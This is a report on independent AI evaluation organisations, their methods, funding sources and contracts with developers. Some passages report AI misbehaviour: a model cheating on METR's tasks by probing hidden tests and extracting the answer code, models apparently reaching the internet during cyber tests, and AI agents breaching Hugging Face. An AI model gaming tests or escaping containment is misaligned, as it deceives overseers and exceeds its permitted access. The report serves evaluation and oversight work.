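# Sustaining independent AI evaluation organisations, and how AI developers support them

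## What do independent AI evaluators do, and who are they?

Independent AI evaluators are organisations that test the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, and report on their risks. They are separate from the small number of companies that develop these models, which include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work. Developers also run their own evaluations and publish the results with the model in a document called a system card. Independent evaluators check those results or look for what the developer missed.

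The main argument for outside evaluators is that a company that has built a model has a conflict of interest in judging it, because it also wants to sell it. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by staff of the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), puts independent checking of companies' claims first among the benefits of outside testing. The institute considers the science too young for an evaluation to certify that a model is safe, and says testers can offer at most a snapshot of a system's abilities and weaknesses.

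There is less agreement on how independent an evaluator has to be. In its 2026 open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, the AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation and research organisations, proposes that, at a minimum, developers should not own or govern the evaluator, have other significant business with it, or pay or reward it in any way that depends on its findings. An evaluator that meets these conditions can still rely on a developer for access to the model, computing credits and permission to publish.

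The tests vary widely in cost and depth. UK AISI's cheapest are automated question sets, where a language model grades the answers against a rubric written by experts. Agent tests give the model tools and a longer task, such as finding a hidden "flag" in a target computer system. In red teaming, specialists manually probe whether the model will give dangerous help. Uplift studies compare people who have the model with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. These studies are too slow to cover every danger, so the institute works in tiers. A light, automated round takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and a worrying result triggers manual work that can last several more weeks.

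### One evaluation from start to finish

The nonprofit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) signed a standard non-disclosure agreement to test OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, and published a summary on 26 June 2026. METR focused on what the model could do rather than whether it had dangerous inclinations, because METR thinks limited capability is currently the more important safeguard against catastrophic loss of control (METR, 2026).

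OpenAI supplied the model through an API, which let METR's software send it tasks. METR received the final checkpoint (the finished version), a "railfree" version without the usual guardrails, and the raw chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes out as it works. OpenAI also provided a setup guide and updated answers to a risk questionnaire from an earlier METR exercise. In *How We Protect Confidential Information*, METR (2026) describes how it sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model, and they discuss it by codename.

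METR then ran its Time Horizon 1.1 suite, a collection of software tasks of different lengths. It uses the suite to estimate a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, at which the model succeeds half the time. This was very hard to estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol because METR caught it cheating more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

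The estimate depended on how METR counted the model's cheating. Counting it as failure, METR's standard practice, gave about 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours, well past the range in which METR trusts its own suite. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours (interval 13 to 11,400 hours). METR declined to call any of these a robust measurement. Its main conclusion was that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and would not enable fully automated AI research. METR based this partly on the long-term trend and partly on other benchmark scores that OpenAI, the model's developer, had shared.

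OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve the text of METR's evaluation before publication. METR says there was an informal understanding that the review would only check for confidential material, and that METR changed no conclusions, takeaways or tone as a result. But METR also says that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and that readers should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

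### Three forms of outside assessment

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) divides the company's outside assessments into three forms. In an independent evaluation, such as METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, the outside team uses its own methods and draws its own conclusion about a capability. In a methodology review, the developer runs the experiments and outsiders examine how it designed and interpreted them. In subject-matter expert probing, specialists try the model on realistic problems from their field and report through structured surveys.

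OpenAI used expert probing for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5. It gave a panel of experts a "helpful-only" model, one that answers any request, however harmful, to use in biological scenarios they devised. The experts scored how much the model's guidance would help someone like themselves compared with a novice. These scores are informed opinions rather than measurements, but they can reflect practical details that a fixed set of questions would miss.

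The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members are developers, sorts outside assessments by purpose. Assessors may confirm what a developer has done, test its claims by different methods, or supply expertise that it lacks. These roles differ in how independent they are. A biologist who fills a gap in a developer's team is working on the developer's question, whereas an outside group with its own methods can ask questions that the developer would not have thought of.

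Methodology reviewers run no tests themselves, but review was more practical than testing for OpenAI's gpt-oss models, released in August 2025. These are open-weight models, so anyone can download the trained parameters and alter them. Testing the models as released would miss the chief danger, which is that somebody retrains them to do harm. OpenAI's researchers therefore retrained gpt-oss to be as capable as they could make it in biology and hacking, a procedure they named malicious fine-tuning. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025) reports that the retrained models performed worse overall than OpenAI's closed model o3 on the company's internal tests. o3 was itself below "High", the capability level in OpenAI's safety policy that the study was meant to check.

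OpenAI says it asked outsiders to examine the method because an outside group would have needed infrastructure and technical expertise that are uncommon beyond the major AI companies to repeat that experiment. METR (2025) describes its job as one of the reviewers, which was deliberately narrow. OpenAI wanted recommendations that were relevant to catastrophic risk, concerned further tests or better ways of drawing out dangerous abilities, and could be implemented by OpenAI within 14 business days. The reviewers read an early draft of the study, a description of the training data and tasks, and transcripts from o4-mini, an older model that had gone through the same treatment. They then met the researchers to ask questions.

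METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several recommendations changed the experiment. OpenAI reran all its models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA, a biology benchmark that tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory procedures, and added procedures with deliberate errors to the fine-tuning data. This benchmark was unusually important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not already passed the expert baseline. OpenAI counted nine of the 17 recommendations as adopted, though METR's own table adds up to eight. OpenAI listed both the adopted and the rejected recommendations in an appendix to the model card.

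OpenAI only partly met one urgent request, which was for clear criteria for classing a model as High. It first said that it decides through a "holistic process", and later that it had set internal thresholds in advance, which it did not share. METR could therefore comment on how OpenAI measured the model but could not inspect the thresholds. METR did not consider whether releasing the weights was wise, because that was out of scope. At OpenAI's request, it also removed from its account a reference to differences between the draft study and the published one. The Frontier Model Forum notes that no methodology review can catch mistakes that emerge when somebody runs the test, because the reviewers only read.

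### The organisations

The Forum's members acknowledge that few organisations can do this work to the standard that developers want. METR is the most prominent of the nonprofits. It began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and announced its move to a standalone nonprofit in December 2023, according to its record of updates. Donations provide most of its funding, and METR states that it has accepted no funding from AI companies, though it makes heavy use of free access to their models. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on particular models between March 2023 and September 2026. Developers cooperated in 12, and METR produced the other three alone, on models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen that were already public.

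SecureBio, also a nonprofit, works on biological risk. Its Virology Capabilities Test was among the outside evaluations of GPT-5. Transluce is a nonprofit laboratory that builds tools for examining how models behave. Epoch AI, which TIME describes as a nonprofit research institute, is best known for measuring AI progress in general, for example with FrontierMath, a set of exceptionally hard problems it developed with mathematicians.

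Among the companies, Irregular specialises in cybersecurity and has tested models for both OpenAI and Anthropic. IT Brief New Zealand reported that Anthropic halted all its cyber evaluations after finding transcripts that suggested models might have reached the internet during tests, and that Irregular, its testing partner, was conducting a separate investigation. Goodfire works on interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) names Faculty, the consultancy Accenture's specialist AI business, as the leader of a programme that places evaluators inside Anthropic. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes a similar arrangement that OpenAI began in November 2026 with four assessors, including Goodfire, METR and Apollo Research.

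Apollo Research has changed its legal form, so older descriptions of it are out of date. It looks for "scheming" (a model covertly pursuing aims of its own) and previously operated under a fiscal sponsor, a charity that houses a project and handles its money. In January 2026 Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose written into its charter, arguing that a nonprofit would struggle to meet the growing demand for its work. It raised money from investors and set up a product team to sell tools that monitor AI agents, while continuing to evaluate models for developers. As a safeguard, it reserved some board seats for directors who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission ahead of other considerations. Whether Apollo can meet the AI Evaluator Forum's condition on other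 commercial business will depend on who buys the monitoring tools.

Governments run the remaining evaluators. UK AISI has built up its testing team since November 2023 and changed its name from AI Safety Institute in February 2025. Its staff can draw on national security knowledge that private groups lack. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. When it was called the US AI Safety Institute, it tested OpenAI's o1 before release, including the model's hacking ability (US AISI, 2024).

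These groups may be less separate than their different legal forms suggest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026), the data scientist Joe Bak-Coleman found names recurring across the boards and staff of the AI Evaluator Forum's twelve members. For example, a METR board member had been a founding adviser to Transluce. He also traces many of the groups to the same pool of philanthropic money. Such overlap is common in a young, specialised field and does not show that any particular finding is wrong, but it does mean that agreement between two evaluators may be weaker confirmation than it looks.

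### Evaluation and audit

Press reports and company statements sometimes call evaluators auditors. An audit is a check of a developer's claims or practices against a stated standard, with an agreed duty to report the result. Most evaluations so far have had neither a stated standard nor a duty to report. An audit can also cover more than the model. A speaker on a Lawfare podcast gave the example of a governance audit, which looks at a company's practices and how its staff operate.

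*Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* (2024) describes METR's early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, published in March 2023, as informal pilots or research collaborations, which some people had mistaken for audits. A non-disclosure agreement covered everything, so METR had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. Nobody had formally agreed that the findings would inform a decision to release. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation. It could not fine-tune GPT-4 and never saw the final version, whose longer context window and better problem-solving were relevant to the abilities being tested.

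Outside assessment has since moved somewhat closer to auditing. In May 2026 METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's written argument about the risks of automated AI research, judging the company's reasoning as well as its model. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave access to their most capable internal models, and METR assessed the risks from AI agents working inside the four companies. Such reviews still have no common standard to apply, and METR was about as cautious about GPT-5.6 Sol as it had been in its first disclaimer two years earlier.

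### What an evaluator needs in order to last

An evaluator needs income, access, skilled staff and freedom to publish. Budgets vary widely between organisations, and the Frontier Model Forum warns that the field cannot reach the depth and scale required without clear economic models. Access can be brief and limited even when a developer is willing to grant it. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that testers sometimes had days where they once had weeks, and often shared a single connection with a cap on use. Skilled staff are scarce because the work requires knowledge of both advanced AI and a field such as biosecurity or computer security. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists expertise first among its requirements, followed by independence.

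A developer gains some influence over an evaluator by supplying either its funding or the model it tests. The contract usually sets out the developer's control over publication. OpenAI's published sample terms allow an assessor to publish research only after the company has approved it in writing. They also treat as confidential any output from a model that is still unreleased on the proposed publication date. An evaluator under such terms is therefore least free to speak before a model is released, when a warning could still affect the decision to release it.

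## Who pays for independent evaluation today?

Developers pay for most of the testing that their system cards describe because they do most of it themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to an evaluator and its funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal. That leaves about 166 outside evaluations, or about two per system card.

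The 68% is a share of evaluations, not of money or labour. An automated question set and a study that takes a team of specialists weeks each count as one evaluation, so outsiders' share of the work could be well above or below 32%. Developers also choose what goes into a system card, so a count based on system cards would probably miss evaluations done without the developer's help, such as METR's reports on DeepSeek and Qwen models.

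The study found that there was little outside evaluation and that the same evaluators assessed several developers. Some received funding from developers they helped evaluate. Most of the evaluators' funding came from a small number of philanthropic, corporate and government sources.

Some overlap is inevitable in such a small field, so the study compared the concentration of funding with what chance allocation would produce. The actual concentration was significantly higher, which makes coincidence an unlikely explanation but doesn't show that funders planned to dominate the field. Foundations that worry about AI risk look for competent groups and can end up funding the same few without any such plan.

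The map also covers only what evaluators and funders disclose. METR names its supporters without giving sums, and some of its money comes through funds run by Longview Philanthropy and Effektiv Spenden, which pool gifts from donors its page does not name. Epoch AI's *Funders* leaves out donations below $70,000 and may leave out paid engagements below $30,000. Funding would be less concentrated than it looks if there are many small unlisted donors, and more concentrated if the usual foundations made the unlisted grants.

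Published donor lists give some idea of which foundations usually fund this work. Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund support METR, Epoch AI and FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety. Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, gives much larger sums to Epoch AI and FAR.AI. Coefficient Giving's main funder is the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook.

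Philanthropic and corporate money are not always clearly separate. *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, an article in the newsletter Inside the Black Box, notes that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who backs the Survival and Flourishing Fund, also led Anthropic's first large investment round in 2021. Tallinn gave Epoch AI a further $600,000 directly in January 2025.

A single evaluation can also have several funders. Open Philanthropy helped to pay for the development of new benchmarks. The British and American government institutes then used some of them, including LAB-Bench, which covers biology research, and Cybench, which covers hacking, to test Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 before release. Taxpayers paid the staff who ran those tests.

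According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), outside evaluations typically happen because a developer either opts in or commissions and pays for them. When a developer only opts in, the evaluator has to find the money elsewhere. METR, Epoch AI, Apollo Research and UK AISI have each done this differently.

### METR

METR's tax return for 2024, which appears in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*, reports revenue of $13.6 million and spending of $8.2 million. Contributions, which include government grants on the American form, made up 99.7% of the revenue, and investment income made up the rest. METR reported no revenue from services, which fits its statement that it takes no payment from AI companies.

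About half of METR's spending in 2024 went on pay. METR ended the year with $5.4 million in net assets, the same amount as its surplus for the year, so it had started 2024 with no reserves of its own. This is expected for an organisation that had only just separated from its parent. The reserve would have lasted about eight months at the 2024 rate of spending, and would run out sooner now because METR has since hired more people.

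METR's first institutional-scale funding came through The Audacious Project, an initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. METR now also lists The Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, people from the trading firm Jane Street and UK AISI among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract to advise the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose AI, on assessing loss-of-control risks.

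The contract buys a defined service, and METR would have to replace the income when it ends, which should be manageable because the contract is small. Donations leave METR freer. Gifts made through the platform it recommends are unrestricted, according to METR's *Why donate?*, although a large foundation may attach a term or a purpose to its own grant. The effect of losing a major donor is harder to judge because METR does not publish the amounts donors give. According to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, METR deliberately diversified away from Open Philanthropy, which gave its predecessor about $1.5 million in 2022. But one or two donors could still provide most of the money.

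Donations let METR do work that nobody has ordered. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a donor update for March to June, covers the risk assessment of four developers' internal models, research on how modelling assumptions affect METR's time-horizon estimates, and the free release of Hawk, METR's software for running large-scale evaluations. A developer that wanted one model tested before a launch would have little reason to pay for any of this.

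METR no longer accepts donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". In an earlier fundraising post, METR said it was open to donations from individual employees who were not senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding, and it listed this among its own conflicting incentives.

This is a large change, because under the old rule employees of the companies that METR assesses could in principle have supplied almost half of its budget. The phrase "at the direction of" also rules out gifts that an employee asks a charitable fund to make. The ban does not mention former employees or people who have invested in a developer, and it does not cover the free use of models, which METR still accepts.

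### Epoch AI

Epoch AI accepts paid work from developers and is more open than METR about the size of the donations it receives. The sums on its list add up as follows.

| Year | All listed donations | From Coefficient Giving |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $2.0 million | $2.0 million |
| 2023 | $7.2 million | $7.1 million |
| 2024 | $4.2 million | $4.1 million |
| 2025 | $10.0 million | $8.6 million |
| 2026 (to October) | $26.7 million | $26.1 million |

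Coefficient Giving accounts for $47.8 million of the $50.1 million in donations for which Epoch AI lists amounts, or about 96%. Its true share is slightly lower, because the list gives no amount for a grant from Schmidt Sciences and omits small gifts. Even so, Epoch AI depends heavily on a single donor, although it lists more than 20 funders and partners.

These totals count gifts in the year donors made them, so they are not annual budgets. Most of the 2026 total is a single $22.7 million grant made in October, which Epoch AI may well spend over several years. A tax return in Epoch AI's name, signed in November 2025 and available at Civic Intelligence, doesn't show its full budget either. It lists unpaid officers and $158 in bank fees, which cannot be the full cost of running a research institute, so another legal entity was presumably still handling most of the money in the period it covers.

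Most of Coefficient Giving's funding for Epoch AI is general support, which Epoch AI can spend as it sees fit. Some grants have a set purpose, such as $2.7 million for a public tracker of data centres and $600,000 for computing.

Epoch AI lists its paid work and other collaborations. It has evaluated models for Google DeepMind and xAI, and developed the FrontierMath benchmark with OpenAI, for which it also carried out a data audit in 2026. Other partners include the European AI Office, the British government, the hedge fund Bridgewater and METR, which worked with Epoch AI on a software engineering benchmark. The list does not give fees, and Epoch AI says only that most of its funding comes from grants and donations.

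METR protects its independence by refusing developers' money, whereas Epoch AI sets conditions on its partnerships. Before taking on a partner, Epoch AI asks whether it will have full editorial control over anything it publishes and whether the work can be public. It makes some exceptions on publication, such as when advising governments on sensitive subjects. It also tries to charge at least as much as industry consultants, so that donors don't subsidise its clients, and it puts any profit into public research. It has committed to disclosing research sponsorship and data access agreements with industry.

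Client projects usually end within a year or two, so Epoch AI has to keep finding new ones. Its clients are varied enough that it could lose any one of them without much damage, but losing Coefficient Giving's donations would be far more serious. Fees bring in less than donations, so Epoch AI would need to expand its commercial work very quickly to fill the gap. That would leave less time for the public research that the fees are supposed to support.

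### Apollo Research and UK AISI

Apollo Research began with grants, but its income has become more commercial since it changed its legal form. Outsiders can compare the types of income that Apollo and METR receive, but cannot easily compare the amounts. An American charity has to publish a yearly return showing its revenue, spending and the pay of its leading staff. A private company does not have to, and a project under a fiscal sponsor, as Apollo previously was, generally has no separate return either.

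Apollo's sources of income differ in how long they last. A developer's fee covers one engagement, and the developer decides whether there will be another. Investors' money lasts until Apollo spends it, and investors expect the company to become more valuable. Sales of monitoring software could be the steadiest source because customers may renew every year, Apollo does not need a developer's invitation, and losing one customer would not stop the others from paying.

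Businesses that use AI already pay other companies to test it. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reports that many companies do this work, including the defence and technology contractor Booz Allen. Booz Allen's head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations do not measure how often a model introduces software vulnerabilities or how much its answers vary between prompts.

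A business has much more reason to pay for information about faults that would affect its own systems than for a public report on whether a model might escape human control. Product sales could therefore keep Apollo in business while drawing its staff away from the evaluations it is known for.

The British government funds UK AISI, which is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its funding therefore does not depend on a foundation's grant cycle or on a developer's willingness to pay a fee. UK AISI can also fund other evaluators, as its place on METR's list of supporters shows.

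However, UK AISI has the most concentrated funding of the four, because one funder provides its whole budget. That money lasts only as long as successive governments renew it, and ministers can change the institute's priorities along with its funding. If the government withdrew its funding, METR and Epoch AI would also be affected, since METR has UK AISI's support and Epoch AI has done consulting for the same department.

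### Redwood Research and the volatility of grants

*Who Funds the Watchdogs* argues that philanthropic funding is fragile, and opens with the example of Redwood Research, whose revenue fell from $10 million in 2023 to $22,060 in 2024. Redwood's tax returns, in ProPublica's *Redwood Research Group Inc*, confirm both figures, but the fall looks less dramatic alongside the returns for all four years.

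| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at end of year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | $13.9 million | $2.3 million | $11.6 million |
| 2022 | $12.0 million | $12.8 million | $10.9 million |
| 2023 | $10.0 million | $12.6 million | $8.3 million |
| 2024 | $0.02 million | $2.9 million | $6.5 million |

Part of the explanation is how charities record grants. Under American accounting rules, a charity generally books the full amount of an unconditional grant in the year it is promised, even if the money has to last longer. In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant to Redwood of $10.7 million over 18 months. Longterm Wiki, which collects records of grants, lists another of $1.3 million. Together they match the $11.97 million in contributions that Redwood reported for 2022, so Redwood almost certainly booked the whole 18-month grant in that year.

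This alone does not explain the fall in 2024. If Redwood had spread the grant evenly from August 2022, only about $0.6 million would have been for 2024. But in June 2023 Open Philanthropy recommended a further $5.3 million, without stating how long it should last. If that grant was also meant to cover 18 months, about $3.5 million of it was for 2024, more than Redwood spent that year. The fall in revenue would then be mostly an effect of bookkeeping, but the length of the grant is a guess.

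Redwood also had enough net assets at the end of 2024 to cover more than two further years of spending at that year's rate. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that Redwood's total assets fell from $12 million to $6.5 million. About two-thirds of that drop matched a fall in what Redwood owed, so the drop overstates how quickly it was using up its reserves.

Redwood shrank a lot, though less than the table implies. GrantExec's *Redwood Research Group Inc* records that Redwood passed on $5.1 million to other organisations in 2023, which leaves about $7.5 million for its own activities. The drop from there to $2.9 million is still steep. But the 2023 return lists four technical staff who left that year, when revenue was $10 million, so the contraction began before the revenue disappeared. Redwood may have expected the gap in revenue, or it may have chosen to shrink for other reasons.

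Redwood is also an unusual example of an evaluator, because it is mainly a research group. Open Philanthropy's grant pages describe it as a research institution working to align advanced AI with human interests. It does sometimes examine a developer's conduct, as in 2026, when OpenAI brought in Redwood and METR after its AI agents breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. But Redwood's accounts for 2023 and 2024 are weak evidence about whether anyone will keep paying for model evaluations.

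Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Redwood now runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, about twelve times what it spent in 2024. If Redwood also books this grant in a single year, its revenue will again seem to jump and then collapse.

### When a funder leaves

Funders that did leave are better evidence of volatility. When the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, about $32 million a year in grants for AI safety ended, according to *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, and recipients had no time to prepare.

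A funder's departure is easier to manage when it is planned. The Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, received nearly half of its operating revenue from Open Philanthropy between 2022 and 2023. In October 2023 Open Philanthropy gave it a final "exit grant" of $1.9 million, which Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety* records as about one year of operating support. That gave the group time to look for new donors, though a year is not long to replace nearly half of an organisation's income.

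Longer grants help organisations plan ahead. Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI* records a grant of $28.7 million over three years, from September 2025. FAR.AI announced its funding for that year in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). The money came from several funders, but this one grant appears to make up most of the total. FAR.AI can plan for three years, but after that most of its income may depend on one decision.

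Newer groups have difficulty getting their first grant. Coordinal Research, an AI safety start-up, asked Coefficient Giving for $1 million and did not get it. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* quotes its founder: "effectively one big funder, and your job is to convince them". The article estimates that Coefficient Giving provides 30 to 40% of all tracked funding for AI safety research. This estimate is rough at best, because the article describes the same $336 million both as the organisation's spending on AI safety since 2017 and as its spending on all causes since 2011. But Coefficient Giving has itself called for more funders to enter the field.

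More funding may be coming, largely from people who have become rich through AI. Stan reports that Alexander Berger, the head of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their stock market listings. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth but have not named recipients. Even a tiny fraction of this money would greatly increase the budgets of organisations that spend around $10 million a year.

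It would also expose them to a new risk. Stan argues that the money for scrutinising AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. If AI shares fell, many donors would cut back at the same time, so having many funders would offer little protection. Epoch AI already has some of this exposure because it invests part of its reserves in semiconductor and AI shares. It reasons that the gains would increase its capacity in the scenarios where its work matters most. But if those shares fell, its investments would lose value just as donors with AI wealth gave less.

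METR's ban on employees' donations means it cannot directly accept much of this new money. It is less clear how the ban would apply if an employee gave to a large foundation that then independently decided to support METR. The employee would not have directed the gift, but the money would still have come from a company that METR assesses. Bak-Coleman doubts that passing the money through a charity is enough to remove the influence.

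## What do developers contribute to evaluators' capacity?

METR takes no money from AI companies, but it still needs their models, and their staff spend time answering its questions. Other evaluators also accept fees, model credits or grants. Some of this support covers only a single test, while some helps build an organisation that can run many. After a three-week testing contract, an evaluator has a fee and some experience, but has to find another client. An evaluator that used a longer grant to hire engineers and write its own testing software still has both when it tests the next model, even if that model comes from another company.

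A series of short contracts can also build an organisation, but only if the fees exceed the evaluator's costs and arrive predictably enough for it to hire permanent staff.

### OpenAI's payments and model credits

OpenAI says it offers to compensate all its outside assessors, either by paying them directly, by helping with the cost of using its models (for example through API credits), or both. Some assessors decline because of their organisation's philosophy. OpenAI says no payment depends on the results.

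Credits matter most for tests of AI agents, because a model may work for hours on one task and the evaluator has to repeat tasks to get a reliable estimate. But they cover only the cost of running the model, not salaries. OpenAI's credits also can't be used to run Claude or Gemini, so an evaluator that wants to compare models must get similar support from each developer or pay for the computing itself.

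Under the rule on results, OpenAI cannot offer a bonus for a favourable report or withhold the fee after a critical one. The rule does not require OpenAI to hire the same assessor again.

OpenAI's sample contract terms also limit what an assessor can reuse from a paid job. One excerpt treats the assessor's "work product" as confidential information, which the assessor may use only to perform services for OpenAI. Another allows research, academic and educational uses, but not commercial ones.

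If an evaluator wrote a new set of hacking tasks under these terms, it could use them in research that OpenAI approved, but it probably could not sell Google a test built on them. Tasks written before the contract would be safer to reuse, because the terms exclude information that the evaluator can show it already had. Evaluators therefore have good reason to develop their tests with grants or their own money, and to finish them before signing a contract with OpenAI.

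Under another excerpt, most of the confidentiality ends after two years, except for trade secrets. By then, newer models may solve the tasks so easily that the results are uninformative.

The terms of the agreement are confidential too. An evaluator bound by that clause could not publish its fee without OpenAI's permission, which may be one reason developers' payments to evaluators are hard to trace. But the excerpts are only illustrative, and OpenAI may agree different terms with different assessors.

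### What OpenAI wants assessors to do

In September 2026 OpenAI published its priorities and principles for outside assessment, in a document by Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with external safety experts. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the document relies on two terms, "safety claim" and "safety case". A safety claim is a specific assertion about a model's safety that can be tested with evidence. It should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. For instance, a company might claim that its safeguards stop a novice who uses the public version of a model from getting useful help with a certain class of pathogen. A safety case combines such claims into an argument that the company is adequately managing the risks of some activity. It also has to state what is uncertain and how much risk remains.

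The document names four areas of work, starting with independent assessment of the safety cases. This would cover the model's training, evaluation, and use inside and outside the company. OpenAI expects several assessors to divide the work by expertise. They would check whether the evidence supports the claims and whether staff kept to the conditions in the safety case. They would also look for training methods that reward a model for deception or getting round restrictions.

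OpenAI also wants outsiders to test its safeguards with "grey box" access, which generally means the tester knows part of how a system works. Assessors would try jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's restrictions) and check whether the safeguards prevent dangerous help with hacking or biology. OpenAI also wants authorised tests under realistic operating conditions, to see how AI agents interact with access controls and with sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain the agents.

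A published list like this helps evaluators plan. A small organisation cannot prepare for every request, but it can hire and build tools for work that a large developer has said it wants. Eight days later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposed a similar design, in which evaluators try to verify or falsify developers' safety claims. The proposal draws on auditing practice in other high-stakes industries and concerns the risk that a scheming model escapes human control. If several developers wrote their claims in a comparable way, an evaluator could reuse much of its method across companies.

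The drawback is that the developer writes the claims. An evaluator that spends its whole budget checking them has no money left to investigate dangers they don't cover. OpenAI says that assessors should be able to challenge its assumptions and find risks it has missed, but no list of tasks can specify in advance how much time this will take, and somebody has to pay for that time. Apollo Research warns that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators have too little access or too few resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions.

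OpenAI's principles give developers time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, and developers may request redactions. OpenAI's 2025 sample terms included a stronger right, that of written approval, so assessors will have more freedom than before if OpenAI's new contracts follow the principles.

OpenAI also contributes guidance on method. Its *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes a playbook on what outside evaluations should disclose, including the system tested, its tools and surrounding software, how the testers tried to draw out its abilities, the resources available, and how they checked the results. METR's widely varying estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol show why such details matter. A new evaluator can apply the playbook to any developer's model at no charge, though it still has to pay staff to do the extra checking and reporting.

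### Grants for new evaluations

In July 2024, Anthropic announced a programme to pay outside organisations to develop new evaluations, rather than to test a particular model. It argued that demand for good safety evaluations was growing faster than supply. It invited proposals for tests for the danger levels in its safety policy, broader measures of advanced capabilities and safety, and tools to make evaluations easier to build. Successful applicants could also consult Anthropic's specialists.

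Anthropic selected the projects itself and announced no total budget. It does not appear to have published a full list of recipients and sums since, so it is hard to judge what the programme achieved. The programme had a clear advantage over a testing contract, because a good evaluation is useful for any developer's models, and Anthropic said it wanted the whole field to benefit. But a grant to develop an evaluation does not cover running it on each new model, or replacing it when models begin to pass it easily.

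The Frontier Model Forum announced the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and philanthropists including the Packard Foundation and Jaan Tallinn together committed more than $10 million to it. The fund was mainly for new evaluations and red-teaming techniques, and was open to independent researchers at universities, research institutes and start-ups. It later invited proposals on other subjects, including biosecurity and cybersecurity.

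At first, the Meridian Institute, a separate nonprofit, administered the fund with advice from a committee that included outside experts and people from AI companies. The Forum took over in 2025, when the institute closed. The Forum's members are developers, so this change brought grant decisions closer to the companies whose models the grantees might test.

Even so, a researcher with a grant from the fund depends less on any one developer than an assessor under contract to one does. The fund's main weakness is its size. Its initial $10 million was less than METR's revenue for 2024, and it had to support many projects. A project grant can pay for a new test, but it is unlikely to cover an organisation's rent and salaries for long after the project ends.

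### The Anthropic–Accenture partnership

Anthropic announced a far larger commitment with the consultancy Accenture on 18 September 2026. Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) reports that each company is committing at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for independent evaluation. In its own announcement, Anthropic used slightly weaker wording, writing that the two companies "expect to invest" these sums.

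Spread evenly, $1 billion over five years is $200 million a year from each company, or $400 million in total. One company's yearly share is about 24 times the $8.2 million METR spent in 2024. METR has grown since, but even if its budget were now five times as large, Anthropic's share would cover it almost five times. Epoch AI lists $50.1 million in donations since 2022, which equals three months of Anthropic's share. The AI Safety Fund's initial $10 million equals about 18 days of that share.

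These comparisons give a sense of scale, but they set a nonprofit's actual running costs against planned investment. The companies may spend slowly at first and more later. "Building capacity" could also include recruitment, training, software and computing. If Anthropic counted free use of Claude towards its billion, for example, it would contribute less cash.

The partnership will evaluate and red-team models, test their safeguards and assess their alignment, meaning whether they pursue the aims their developers intend. Anthropic expects Accenture to bring its knowledge of how businesses use AI. That knowledge could help find faults that appear only when a business connects a model to its customer records or payment systems. It is less obviously useful for finding out whether a model is hiding its aims, which is Apollo's speciality. Much will depend on whom Faculty, the Accenture business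 that leads the partnership, can hire.

#### Who controls the money

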